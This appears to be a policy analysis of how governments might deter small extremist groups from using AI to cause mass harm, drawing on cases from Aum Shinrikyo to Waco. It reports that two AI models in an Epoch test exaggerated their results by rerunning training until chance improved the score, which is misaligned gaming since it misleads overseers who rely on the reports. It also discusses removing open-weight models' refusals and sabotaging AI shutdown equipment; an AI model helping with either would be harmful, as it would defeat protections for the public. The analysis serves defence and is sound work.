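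The crackdown argument works only if the researcher has time to wait. If the researcher thinks governments are about to ban frontier training anyway, threatening a ban adds nothing to what they already expect to lose. Aum attacked the subway when it expected a police raid within days. Trager and Zagorcheva suggest that Egypt's success against the militant group Islamic Jihad may have had a similar effect on Ayman al-Zawahiri, who turned from fighting the Egyptian government to working with Osama bin Laden. A dying researcher who wants to see the successor arrive also has no reason to wait for a victory fifty years away.

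People also differ in whether they care who achieves the goal. If they do not care, a government could break up their group and disgrace their leader without changing their minds, as long as they expected others to carry on. To change them, it would have to threaten the whole cause. By contrast, someone who longs to personally bring the successor into the world will find little comfort in hearing that it will arrive without their help.

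A person who wants human extinction by any means has even less to fear from a crackdown on AI, because they could look for another route, such as a pathogen. Davis and Jenkins proposed discouraging biological attacks on the United States by publicizing that a disease such as smallpox would spread to the Middle East and kill huge numbers of people there. That might restrain a militant fighting on behalf of those people, but someone who wanted everyone dead would welcome the spread.

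### When pressure confirms a prophecy

Some groups expect persecution. A threat to destroy such a group may strengthen its leader by convincing members that the leader was right.

The Branch Davidians, a religious community near Waco, Texas, believed their leader, David Koresh, could explain the seven seals in the Book of Revelation. He taught that a corrupt government would attack God's people before the end of the world. On February 28, 1993, federal agents came to arrest him and search for illegal weapons. Four agents and six Branch Davidians died in the violence that day, and the FBI surrounded the group's building for 51 days.

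FBI negotiators persuaded 35 people to leave, 21 of them children. Meanwhile, other FBI officials increased the pressure by cutting off the electricity, crushing vehicles and playing loud recordings at night. Some of this came soon after people had been allowed out, so those still inside had reason to think that cooperation would bring more punishment. A believer could also see the armored vehicles outside as the attack that Koresh had predicted.

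On April 14 Koresh said he would surrender after writing an explanation of the seven seals. Two scholars of religion who had tried to reason with him in his own biblical terms thought he meant it. The FBI had reason to doubt him, because he had promised to come out on March 2 and then said God had told him to wait. On April 19 the FBI used armored vehicles to pump tear gas into the building. Fires broke out and 76 people died, including Koresh and more than 20 children. A government-appointed investigator later concluded that Branch Davidians had started the fires.

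Nobody can know whether Koresh would have surrendered if the FBI had waited. He may have been stalling, and he faced prosecution over the deaths of federal agents. But the pressure did not make him give up, and the destruction of his group gave other extremists a grievance. Exactly two years later, Timothy McVeigh bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City, killing 168 people, partly in revenge for Waco.

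An earlier siege shows that armed believers in a coming apocalypse can be persuaded to surrender. The Covenant, the Sword, and the Arm of the Lord was a white supremacist group with a fortified settlement in Arkansas. Its members had stockpiled weapons and about 30 gallons of potassium cyanide. They hoped to poison city water supplies because they thought this would hasten the return of the Messiah, but they had far too little cyanide to poison a large city's water.

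In April 1985 about 300 officers surrounded the settlement. The group's leader, James Ellison, had prepared his followers for such a confrontation. The FBI commander, Danny Coulson, negotiated with Ellison and his deputy, and brought in Robert Millar, a preacher Ellison trusted, to talk to him. Ellison surrendered after four days, and nobody was killed. The officers had made it clear that resistance would fail, but had given the people inside a believable way to come out alive. Millar's role supports the National Academies' advice to use go-betweens when a group distrusts the government.

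The Arkansas negotiators had an easier task than those at Waco, because nobody had died before the talks began and Ellison did not face charges of killing federal agents. Still, negotiation also worked in 1996, when the FBI peacefully ended a standoff with the Montana Freemen, an armed antigovernment group, after 81 days of talks.

Negotiators can safely wait when the people inside a building can do little harm to anyone outside it. But an AI group might have a dangerous model running on rented computers hundreds of miles away. Police would then have to shut down those computers before negotiators could safely wait, and the group's members might take the shutdown as the attack they had been expecting.

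## Making the attempt fail or look hopeless

A barrier that stops an attempt works whatever the attacker wants. Whether it also discourages people from trying depends on what else they would like to do.

A strong lock deters a burglar if it makes another house, or a job, look like the better choice. Someone who cares only about human extinction has no better use for their time than trying to cause it. A plan with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success may still appeal to them if failure wouldn't use up anything they need for a later attempt. If a new barrier cuts the chance to 1 in 10,000, the plan may still be their best one, in which case they will go ahead. Even then, the barrier would prevent nine out of ten attempts that would otherwise have succeeded.

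### What discourages committed actors

Even a fanatic has a reason to be careful with an attempt that uses up money, materials or skilled help. Suppose the ten people who want to modify an open-weight model can afford 20 months of rented chips, and each attempt takes a month. A barrier that doubles the time each attempt takes leaves them with ten attempts instead of 20, which gives them a reason to drop their weakest ideas.

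A group may also hold back for fear of wasting its one chance. If it has found an unguarded way into a dangerous system, for example, the owner will probably close it after the first attempt.

Leaders fear humiliation, but a failure embarrasses a leader only if his followers hear of it. Asahara didn't lose face when the liquid he had ordered sprayed over Tokyo proved harmless, presumably because few people outside his inner circle knew what it was supposed to do. Exposing a failed plot could make its leader look ridiculous, though it could also bring him the attention he wanted.

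Defenders can also use uncertainty. A cloud company might announce that it inspects training runs without describing every inspection, so that a group could never be sure its run would go undetected. The group has to know that hidden defences exist, but not how they work. This is likely to work best on cautious people. Someone who believes that destiny protects them may assume that a defence they can't see isn't there.

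### Persistence and switching weapons

In 1984 the Irish Republican Army (IRA) bombed a hotel in Brighton but failed to kill the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher. Kallenborn and Ackerman quote the maxim associated with the group: "We only have to be lucky once." Aum was as persistent as the IRA.

Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, finds that despite the group's ample money, staff and motivation, it faced major obstacles in both obtaining dangerous strains and spreading them. He also suggests that a paranoid, fantasy-prone group is unlikely to exercise sound scientific judgment. These obstacles prevented mass killing with germs, but Aum turned to sarin instead.

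Attackers with more conventional aims switch methods too. US airports began screening all passengers in 1973, and hijackings fell sharply, but other kinds of hostage-taking increased. Officials can therefore overestimate a barrier's success if they count only the attacks it was built to stop.

For someone who wants human extinction, however, most substitutes are much less effective than the original weapon. The man who bombed the fertility clinic in Palm Springs killed only himself. A barrier that leaves such a person with nothing deadlier than a bomb greatly reduces the number of people they can kill, even though it doesn't change what they want.

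### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose attempts are independent and each has a 2 percent chance of success. The chance that 20 attempts all fail is 0.98^20, or about 67 percent, which leaves about a 33 percent chance of at least one success. By the 35th attempt, that chance passes 50 percent.

This assumes that the group survives every failure. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt succeeds and *d* the chance that a failed attempt leads police to the group and ends its work. The chance that an attempt fails and the group can still try again is *r* = (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). Over *n* attempts, the total chance of success is

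*p*(1 − *rⁿ*)/(1 − *r*).

With *p* = 0.02 and up to 20 attempts, the results are:

| Chance that a failure ends the group's work | Chance that the group ever succeeds |
|---|---|
| 0 percent | 33 percent |
| 10 percent | 16 percent |
| 25 percent | 7.5 percent |
| 50 percent | 4 percent |
| 100 percent | 2 percent |

Catching the group after even one failure in ten cuts the risk by about half. Halving *p* to 1 percent without detection would reduce it slightly less, to 18 percent. Detection can also discourage a group that can wait, because it makes failure more damaging to the cause.

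Detection is much less effective against many separate actors. If 20 groups each make one attempt, arresting each group afterwards still leaves a 33 percent chance that at least one succeeds. Defenders can lower that chance only by finding the groups before they act, making each attempt harder, or learning enough from one failure to block the others.

Real attempts are rarely independent. A "2 percent chance" might mean the group's method has a 2 percent chance of working at all, in which case trying it 20 times does not improve the odds. A group that learns from its mistakes is much more dangerous. If its chance of success starts at 2 percent and rises by one percentage point after each failure, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is about 92 percent. Investigators therefore gain most by catching a group before it has learned much.

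### Barriers around AI in late 2026

Neighbors complained about the smell when Aum released anthrax, but a group experimenting with an AI model on its own computers could fail many times without anyone noticing. *d* might therefore be close to zero until the group tried something in the outside world.

The group would face more barriers if it used a closed model, which the developer keeps on its own computers and lets customers reach over the internet.

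| Barrier | Group using a closed model | Group using an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for training | The developer has already trained the model | The developer has already trained the model |
| Control of the weights | The group would have to steal them | None, because the weights are public |
| Identity checks | Possible when opening an account | Possible when renting chips, but not on the group's own machines |
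| Model safeguards | Refusals, monitoring and bans | Refusals, which users can often remove |
| Defences against the harm itself | Yes | Yes |

The group would download a finished model, because training a frontier model itself would take far more compute than ten people could afford. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that even Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model from January 2026, took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train. That is roughly an eleventh of Epoch's more speculative estimate for GPT-5, a closed model released less than six months earlier that scored only slightly higher on Epoch's general index.

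Identity checks are weak against people with clean records, but they remove anonymity, so a suspicious request can lead investigators to a real person. A group can avoid the checks by running an open-weight model at home, which is becoming more practical. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match frontier performance within a year or less. The most capable open-weight models are usually too large for an ordinary home computer, so a group that wanted one might still need to rent chips.

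Models are also getting cheaper to run. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models, compared prices in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later, cost 28 cents. A group with a fixed budget could therefore make more than 40 times as many attempts, which may matter as much to a persistent group as having a better model.

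Safeguards on the best closed models can be strong. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the biosecurity organization's tests of OpenAI's latest flagship model on requests related to biological misuse. On one test, every version with the full safeguards intended for the public refused all the requests, but an early version with the outer layer of safeguards switched off rarely refused them. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused them all. The outer layer had been making up for a weakness in the model itself, which testers found before the public release.

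These safeguards also get in the way of legitimate research. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher asked several models about a laboratory method used to diagnose infections. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The older Opus 5 and four open-weight models answered, and the cheapest answer cost five cents. A colleague who knew the subject rated that answer above Opus 5's. This was one question with one grader, but if strict refusals push honest scientists towards open-weight models, closed developers will see less of how people use AI in biology.

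Open-weight developers can train their models to refuse harmful requests, but users can often undo this training. AISI points out that developers also permanently lose the ability to monitor users, ban them or improve safeguards on existing copies. Releasing the weights therefore makes attempts easier and failed ones harder to detect.

Defences against the harm itself do not depend on which model the group used. They include software security updates, vaccines and the ability to shut down a data center running a dangerous system. Jackson (2008), in *Consequence Prevention*, recommends combining measures that stop terrorist attacks with measures that limit the damage, because nobody knows exactly what form an attack will take. This combination suits AI well because the threat can change within months.

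AI is putting these defences under pressure too. An October 2026 report on Epoch AI's page describes how GLM-5.3, another open-weight model, turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users. Defenders therefore have to deliver fixes faster, and they can use the same models to find flaws first.

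### How far open-weight models lag behind

Defenders can use the time between a closed model's release and the arrival of an equally capable open-weight model to prepare. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in general capability in the first part of 2026. For hacking, AISI put the lag at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a different index in October and got a figure at the upper end of AISI's July range.

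The lag varies with the difficulty of the task, so a single number can't fully describe it. One AISI test simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that the open-weight Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable US models reached step 28.5. An attacker who must complete a long plan gains little from a model that stops halfway. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, so getting as far on a real, well-guarded network would be harder.

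Open-weight models have since improved. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. The model matched a leading closed model from June on three new and better-defended test networks. Neither model completed AISI's hardest test.

Closed models have since moved ahead again. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run, without human help. The testers had disabled the models' hacking safeguards, so an ordinary customer would not get the same results. But if open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, one with abilities similar to GPT-6.2 Astra's could arrive between March and June 2027, and its users would be able to remove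 any safeguards.

Reassuring test results for open-weight models can quickly go out of date. For *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, published in August 2025, OpenAI trained its open-weight model gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The resulting model was still weaker than o3, a closed model that OpenAI considered below its high-risk threshold in biology. By April 2026, however, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored about 11 points higher than gpt-oss on Epoch AI's general index, a larger gap than the roughly eight points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

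### How much AI helps a novice

Researchers use "uplift" to mean the ability AI gives someone beyond what they could do with the internet alone. The results of two studies from February 2026 seem to conflict on how large this uplift is in biology.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices difficult problems to solve at a computer, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it, and beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores, though the experts had no AI and much less time. Nearly 90 percent of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

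Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested 153 novices working alone in a real laboratory over eight weeks on tasks that model the process of making a virus. Only 5.2 percent of those with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those with the internet alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group tended to get further before failing, however. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the data fit anything from a modest decrease to a 2.6-fold increase.

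The simplest explanation is that giving the right answer is easier than carrying out the work. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks and found that the models had also often given bad advice. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes. On one task, only 29 people in the AI group had a workable plan, rather than the 56 suggested by the original figures. Twelve succeeded in the laboratory, so the success rate among people with a sound plan was about 41 percent, not the 21 percent that had made a lack of practical skill look like the main obstacle.

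The laboratory result is therefore a poor guide to what a novice could do with a model from late 2026. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on attackers' inexperience. But the trial was easier in some ways than a real attempt would be. Participants had an equipped laboratory, materials, and models without their usual safety filters. They did not have to hide from the police, and completing the tasks would not have produced a weapon.

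### Could a small group cause an AI catastrophe?

Skeptics can point out that violent groups have always wanted to do far more damage than they could manage. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism's Existential Threat* argues that an attack capable of ending humanity would require extraordinary scientific and practical ability. A pathogen, for example, would have to keep spreading despite government quarantines and vaccines. Governments and AI companies would have far more compute than the attackers, and usually better models. A small group would also need to succeed at many steps. If it had an 80 percent chance at each of ten steps, its chance of completing all ten would be about 11 percent.

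The opposing argument is that AI could improve the odds at every step at once. If the chance of success at each of the ten steps rose from 80 to 95 percent, the plan's overall chance would rise to about 60 percent. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a hypothetical scenario in which small groups that want to kill everyone train themselves and their AI systems in realistic simulations until they have removed the points of failure, and then attack. The simulations let them make the repeated attempts in private, where a failure sets them back little and alerts nobody.

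The scenario shows how a catastrophe could happen, but not that one is likely. It depends on simulations good enough to predict how people, laboratories and governments would respond to something that has never happened. Defenders could also use such simulations, and the plotters would still have to obtain real equipment.

A group might also try to create a dangerous AI system rather than use one as an assistant. Kallenborn and Ackerman note that terrorists could ignore research on making AI safe. This would give them an advantage over careful developers only if safety work were the main thing slowing those developers down. If the main obstacle were compute or a scientific breakthrough, the group would have to wait for someone else to overcome it and then publish the result or lose control of it.

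On present evidence, a small group using an open-weight model is much more likely to cause a serious but limited disaster than to end humanity. That estimate could change quickly. Open-weight models in late 2026 are roughly as capable as the best closed models were in the middle of the year, and the laboratory trial tested models that are now more than a year old.

A group could also take the less demanding route of stopping other people from preventing a catastrophe. Kallenborn and Ackerman call such an attack an "existential spoiler." For example, a group might sabotage the equipment that operators would need to shut down a dangerous AI system, which could take only modest skill and perhaps one sympathetic employee. The sabotage would matter only if such a system were already out of control and there was no other way to stop it. A second, independent way to shut the system down would defeat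 most plans of this kind, even if nobody knew about the plotters.

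## Deterring the specialists a project would need

Someone who values a catastrophe above everything else may have to work with people who don't. A group that wants to modify an open-weight model needs an engineer to do it, someone to rent the chips and someone to pay for them. If the only engineer they can find refuses for fear of prison, the plan stops, however devoted the others are.

### A project as a set of roles

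Trager and Zagorcheva treat a terrorist group as a system of leaders, financiers, suppliers, foot soldiers and preachers, some of whom are easier to deter than others. Financiers are sometimes less fanatical than the rest, and after a large attack investigators can concentrate on tracing the money. Pursuing one financier abroad may require more diplomatic favors than the case seems worth, but it also gives the next financier a reason to refuse to fund an attack.

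One way to measure a person's commitment is by the smallest expected loss that would make them refuse to take part. Suppose this figure is 10,000 for the founder, 50 for the funder and 20 for the engineer. An expected loss of 20 stops the project if nobody else can do the engineering. If the founder knows another engineer whose figure is 5,000, the threat has to deter the funder instead, which takes an expected loss of 50. The group will pick the most willing person it can find for each role, so the project is as easy to deter as the least willing of those people.

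In a footnote, Trager and Zagorcheva warn that deterring particular individuals slows a group only when replacements are scarce, which they often aren't in modern terrorist networks. Specialists are harder to replace than foot soldiers. Suppose nine out of ten qualified people would refuse to help. A group that approached one qualified person would have a 10 percent chance of filling the post. With five candidates the chance would be 41 percent, and with 20 it would be 88 percent, but each additional person approached might inform the police. A project with five such posts and five candidates for each would have about a 1.2 percent chance of filling them all. These figures assume that the candidates decide independently, and friends from the same movement might not.

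An AI project would need some or all of these roles:

| Role | Work | What the person could lose | Ease of replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Invents methods that nobody has published | Career, reputation among colleagues, freedom | Very hard |
| Engineer | Modifies and runs existing models | Well-paid work, freedom | Moderate, since many people have the skills |
| Buyer | Obtains chips or cloud accounts | Business, access to suppliers, freedom | Easy unless suppliers check identities carefully |
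| Funder | Pays for computing and wages | Property, social standing, freedom | Hard for an expensive project, easy for a cheap one |

The roles a project needs depend on the plan. Training a new frontier model would take many people in every row, while modifying an open-weight model might take one engineer with savings. An employee of an existing AI laboratory might fill several roles alone.

### Why early threats work better

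Mohammed Atta, who led the September 11 hijackers, began planning and recruiting in Hamburg as early as 1996, according to Trager and Zagorcheva. He and his associates then spent five years arranging money, visas, housing and flight lessons. They could have abandoned the plot at any stage, and the authorities could have given them a reason to stop.

Suppose a recruit values success at 1,000 and sees a 1 in 4 chance of a punishment they rate as a loss of 100, for an expected loss of 25. At the start, the plan has a 1 in 50 chance of working, so joining is worth only 20 and the recruit refuses. On the eve of the attack, the chance of success has risen to 4 in 5, so going ahead is worth 800 and even certain punishment would not deter them. A government that threatens people at the start can therefore deter them with a lighter sentence or a lower chance of detection than it would need later.

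An early threat can deter even people who are ready to die. Someone who would give their life if success were certain may refuse to spend years on a project that will probably fail. An engineer would also give up several years of salary. The threat still fails against someone who values success highly enough, so Trager and Zagorcheva recommend it for the less motivated members of a network.

Early steps are also the hardest to detect. Thousands of people download models, rent chips and train models further for ordinary reasons, so police can rarely recognize a plot from these acts alone. The plotters differ in their purpose, and at first the only outsiders who know it may be the people they have tried to recruit.

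### How Aum recruited scientists

Aum recruited specialists before asking them to do anything terrible. According to a 1995 US Senate staff statement, reprinted in *The Aum Shinrikyo yoga cult* (2013), the movement actively recruited scientists and technical experts in Japan and Russia. Bleek writes that Aum attracted people who felt their lives lacked purpose and spirituality, and that some of the early members became its inner circle. The earliest members had joined a peaceful yoga and meditation group, years before it had a weapons program they could refuse to work on.

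Seiichi Endo, who led Aum Shinrikyo's biological work, had studied agricultural and veterinary medicine and then virology. He joined the cult while still a student, according to Facts and Details' *Trials of Aum Shinrokyo Cult Members and Fate of the Cult*. It is less clear what later recruits knew. The fullest study, *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011), relies on interviews and correspondence with former leaders, who may have preferred to remember being drawn in gradually.

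Endo was not a microbiologist, and Bleek thinks he lacked practical knowledge of working with bacteria. According to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Danzig said at the study's launch that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a properly trained chemist can follow a recipe. One experienced microbiologist might therefore have helped Aum more than another million dollars, but there is no sign that fear of punishment kept microbiologists away.

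Aum's chemist Masami Tsuchiya made its sarin. In DOAM's *Aum Shinrikyo's power of persuasion* (2015), a man recalls spending up to ten hours a day trying to talk Tsuchiya out of the movement. Tsuchiya was older, looked down on him and eventually went back to Aum. The man thinks there would probably have been no sarin attacks if he had succeeded. He may be right. Aum had money and time to look for another chemist, but after an accident stopped work at its sarin plant in the summer of 1994, it reportedly tried and failed to hire Russian chemical-weapons engineers.

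Leaving Aum Shinrikyo was much harder than joining. By 1994 members of the inner circle shared the guilt for earlier crimes and knew that the group had killed Shuji Taguchi when he wanted to leave. Anyone thinking of leaving had to fear both the police and the other members. Bleek thinks the smaller crimes had also lowered members' inhibitions against larger ones.

One Aum member seems to have refused to take part in an attack by secretly sabotaging it. Shortly before the sarin attack, Aum planned to spray botulinum toxin from briefcases at Kasumigaseki station, and the member reportedly chose not to load the sprayers with it. The toxin would probably have been harmless, like Aum's earlier batches, and nothing suggests that the member feared the law. But a specialist who deliberately does the job badly can ruin an attack without escaping or confessing.

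Threats can't deter people who don't know what they are helping with, and many workers in Aum's weapons plants probably didn't know. Dividing the work so that they didn't need to know made members less likely to object on moral grounds. An AI group could similarly hire a contractor to remove a model's refusals and describe the work as a safety test.

### Engineers who believe

A government that counts on specialists being reluctant to help assumes that technical people are less committed than their leaders. *Engineers of Jihad*, by the social scientists Gambetta and Hertog, gives a reason to doubt this. It found that engineers were strongly overrepresented among the graduates in violent Islamist groups, both in the Muslim world and in the West.

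Gambetta and Hertog's list for the Muslim world covers 404 members of violent groups, from 30 nationalities. Carnegie's *Engineers of Jihad* (2009), a summary of a talk by Hertog, reports that about 44 percent of those whose subject of study was known had a background in engineering. Engineers' share of the graduates on the list was three times their share of all graduates. This doesn't mean that an engineer is likely to be a terrorist. The list covers a few hundred people from countries with an enormous number of engineers, so an engineering background would be useless for picking out suspects.

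Hertog found no evidence that engineers are overrepresented because terrorists recruit them to build bombs. Violent left-wing groups also built bombs but had almost no engineers. Good Authority's *This is the group that's surprisingly prone to violent extremism* reports that Gambetta and Hertog also rejected the explanation that a few engineers happened to join early and brought in their friends. It also reports that in non-violent Islamic groups, graduates of other subjects were overrepresented instead.

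That leaves two explanations, which could both be true. One is that engineering and some kinds of extremism appeal to the same sort of mind. Reading Religion's *Engineers of Jihad*, a review of the pair's later book, lists traits such as a need for certainty and a liking for simple explanations. The other is frustrated ambition, since many countries in the Muslim world trained engineers and then had no good jobs for them. Saudi Arabia, where engineers had better prospects, is an exception to the pattern. Of the 25 people involved in the September 11 attacks, seven of the ten non-Saudis were engineers, but only one of the fifteen Saudis was.

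If ambition matters, a well-paid AI engineer should be easier to deter than an unemployed graduate in Cairo was, because the engineer has more to lose. If personality matters more, some engineers will be believers before anyone recruits them. The same review also reports that engineers were less likely than others to leave violent religious groups. The Saudi figures support the ambition explanation, but they come from a single plot. Neither explanation has been tested on people who want AI to replace humanity.

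### Giving specialists a reason to refuse

The most direct way to deter specialists is to make it a crime to knowingly help. US law already makes it a crime to provide money, equipment or expert advice knowing that someone will use it to prepare certain terrorist offenses. After the Tokyo subway attack, Japan banned making or possessing sarin and made it a crime to knowingly supply money, buildings or equipment for producing it.

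The requirement that a person help "knowingly" protects lawful research. A scientist who publishes a cheaper way to train models will help thousands of strangers, one of whom may be dangerous. If the scientist could go to prison for failing to foresee this, the safest course would be to publish nothing. But the requirement also gives helpers a reason not to ask questions and plotters a reason to tell them as little as possible.

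Clear warnings make it harder for specialists to claim ignorance. A government could tell engineers and cloud companies which requests ought to worry them, such as one from a client who wants a model to stop refusing questions about pathogens and won't explain why. A vague warning about "dangerous modifications" would mostly frighten honest people. The warning would also have to explain how safety researchers could show that their work was legitimate, because they remove models' safeguards to find out how much harm the models could do, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

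Professional sanctions need less proof than a prosecution, which makes them faster but also easier to abuse. AI researchers don't need a license, as doctors do, so the equivalent sanction would be losing a job, a university post or the chance to publish. That would matter a great deal to someone with a career, but it would have meant little to the Aum members who had already renounced ordinary life. Employers who imposed these sanctions on people for writing that AI might be a worthy successor would be punishing a lawful opinion and leaving those people with less to lose.

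A specialist who becomes suspicious also needs someone to tell. A 2025 California law protects certain employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks, but it would not cover a freelancer working for a small group of strangers. Wider protection would have to include people who are honestly mistaken, or few would risk speaking up. It would also lead to some false reports about unusual but lawful projects. Investigators could limit the harm from these by checking a report quietly before seizing anyone's computers or telling their employer.

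Specialists who have already broken the law also need a way out, because otherwise the threat of prison gives them a reason to carry on. Japan's sarin law reduces or waives the punishment of anyone who prepares to release the gas but surrenders before the attack begins. A similar rule for AI would have to be well known in advance. The courts treated many members of Aum fairly leniently after the subway attack, but a member wondering in 1994 whether to go to the police had no way of knowing this would happen. Facts and Details reports that 87 members received suspended sentences, 80 went to prison for fixed terms and five received life.

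Leniency can also be abused. Someone might help a plot for a year and confess only when it began to fail, or try to earn a lighter sentence by exaggerating what law-abiding colleagues had done. Offering the best terms to those who come forward earliest, and checking what they say, would reduce both problems. The offer would also have to include protection from the group, which Taguchi would have needed more than a shorter sentence.

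### When AI can do the specialist's work

All these tools depend on a project needing people. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, has no career or freedom to lose. A closed model that refuses a dangerous request can obstruct a project much as a reluctant specialist would, but an open-weight model with its refusals removed does not.

The best evidence on how much research AI can now do comes from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. It spent 11 weeks examining research at Anthropic, a leading AI company. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of this acceleration to AI, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*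 (Lorica, 2026). The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks the effect on individual researchers must be much larger. Developing new methods takes computing power for experiments as well as human work. In the simple model in Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the two matter about equally, so for research to go two to three times as fast, people must get four to nine times as much work done. She thinks they currently get perhaps ten times as much done, because good ideas also get harder to find, but says this estimate is very uncertain.

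If ten is about right, one committed researcher could do work that used to take a whole team, so a group would need to persuade fewer people. But a small group doesn't have Anthropic's computing power. In the same model, ten times as much human work with no extra computing makes research only about 3.2 times as fast (the square root of ten).

An AI model that speeds up an expert may also be unable to replace one. In October 2026, Epoch AI published a test of whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. Epoch gave Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of chip time each. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for slower training, and that Fable 5's technique achieved no real improvement. Newer models that had probably seen the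 human method during training did better but could not fully match it.

Both models also exaggerated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, although their reasoning showed they knew this was misleading. Epoch AI's researchers caught this because they were experts and checked. A group without an expert might wrongly believe its project had worked. For now, such a group still needs at least one person who can tell good results from bad, because it can't trust the assistant to do so.

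Inventing a method is harder than what most plotters would have to do, since they could use published ones. But AI also falls short on more routine work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best models scored 65 percent on a set of Epoch AI's own office and research tasks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of the newer models tested in a later round met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

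These limits may not last. Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better than models from a year ago would have, and METR found no obvious bottleneck to stop the acceleration over the next year. Small gains in automation could make a large difference to a group that struggles to recruit. In the example with five posts, the group had about a 1.2 percent chance of filling them all. If AI took over three, the chance of filling the other two would be about 17 percent. If it took over four, the chance of filling the last one would be 41 percent.

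The people who remained would probably be the funder and the buyer, who has to show a supplier some identification. Cheaper models would make even the funder easier to do without. In the example with the founder, the funder and the engineer, an expected loss just above 20 stopped the project because the engineer would refuse. If AI replaced the engineer, the loss would have to exceed 50. If the founder could also fund the project alone, it would have to exceed 10,000.

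## Informants and undercover agents in closed groups

Anyone a plotter tries to recruit can go to the police. Police can also place an undercover agent inside a group. Either can expose a plot, and the fear of an informer may stop one from forming, because people who suspect an informer are slower to share plans or take in strangers.

### Who can report from inside

| Source | What they can tell the police | How long it takes |
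|---|---|---|
| Walk-in informant, who comes forward unasked | What the group has already shown or told them | No time, but police cannot choose when anyone will come |
| Recruited member, who already belongs and agrees to report | Old secrets and new plans, since the others trust them | Until police find a member willing to cooperate |
| Undercover officer, who joins under a false name | New plans, with recordings and testimony for a trial | Weeks to years |
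| Online persona, a false identity used only on the internet | What members write, post and say on calls | Hours to create, then days or weeks to get in |

These roles can overlap. Larry Grathwohl told the U.S. Senate that recruiters for Weatherman, a militant left-wing group, approached him in Cincinnati in 1969. He thought them "a little crazy" and reported them to the police, who asked him to attend a meeting. He later joined the group. FBI agents eventually infiltrated its underground successor, but that took years, according to Time's *After years of burrowing, FBI moles get their radicals*.

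### Two recruits in Chicago

RISE, which wanted to repopulate the Earth with a chosen few, is the closest known match to a small AI group planning mass death. Its founders were Steven Pera, 18, and Allen Schwander, 19, students at Chicago City College. *The Rise and Fall of R.I.S.E* (Koerner, 2013) quotes a case study that dates the group to November 1971. Schwander planned for sixteen members, in eight couples. *Historical Trends Related to Bioterrorism* (Tucker, 1999) reports that the founders had eight kinds of pathogen and at first meant to attack the whole world, but later narrowed their target to five states around Chicago.

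*Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* (Carus 1998) gives the fullest account of how the plot ended. Staff at a hospital laboratory where Pera volunteered found him growing cultures unrelated to their research. They destroyed the cultures and threw him out, but nothing in Carus's account suggests that they called the police. Pera still had access to a laboratory at his college.

On January 16, 1972, when the group had seven or eight members, two recruits went to the police. Each had received two injections against typhoid and was due a third, so they could tell police who was involved, which disease the founders had chosen and what they planned to do with it. Police put a heavy guard on the city's two main water treatment plants and arrested both founders two days later. Tests apparently confirmed that the founders possessed typhoid bacteria.

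The chlorine in Chicago's water would probably have killed the bacteria, but police were right not to rely on that. They believed the founders would act within days. The group was only two months old, so an undercover officer could hardly have joined in time.

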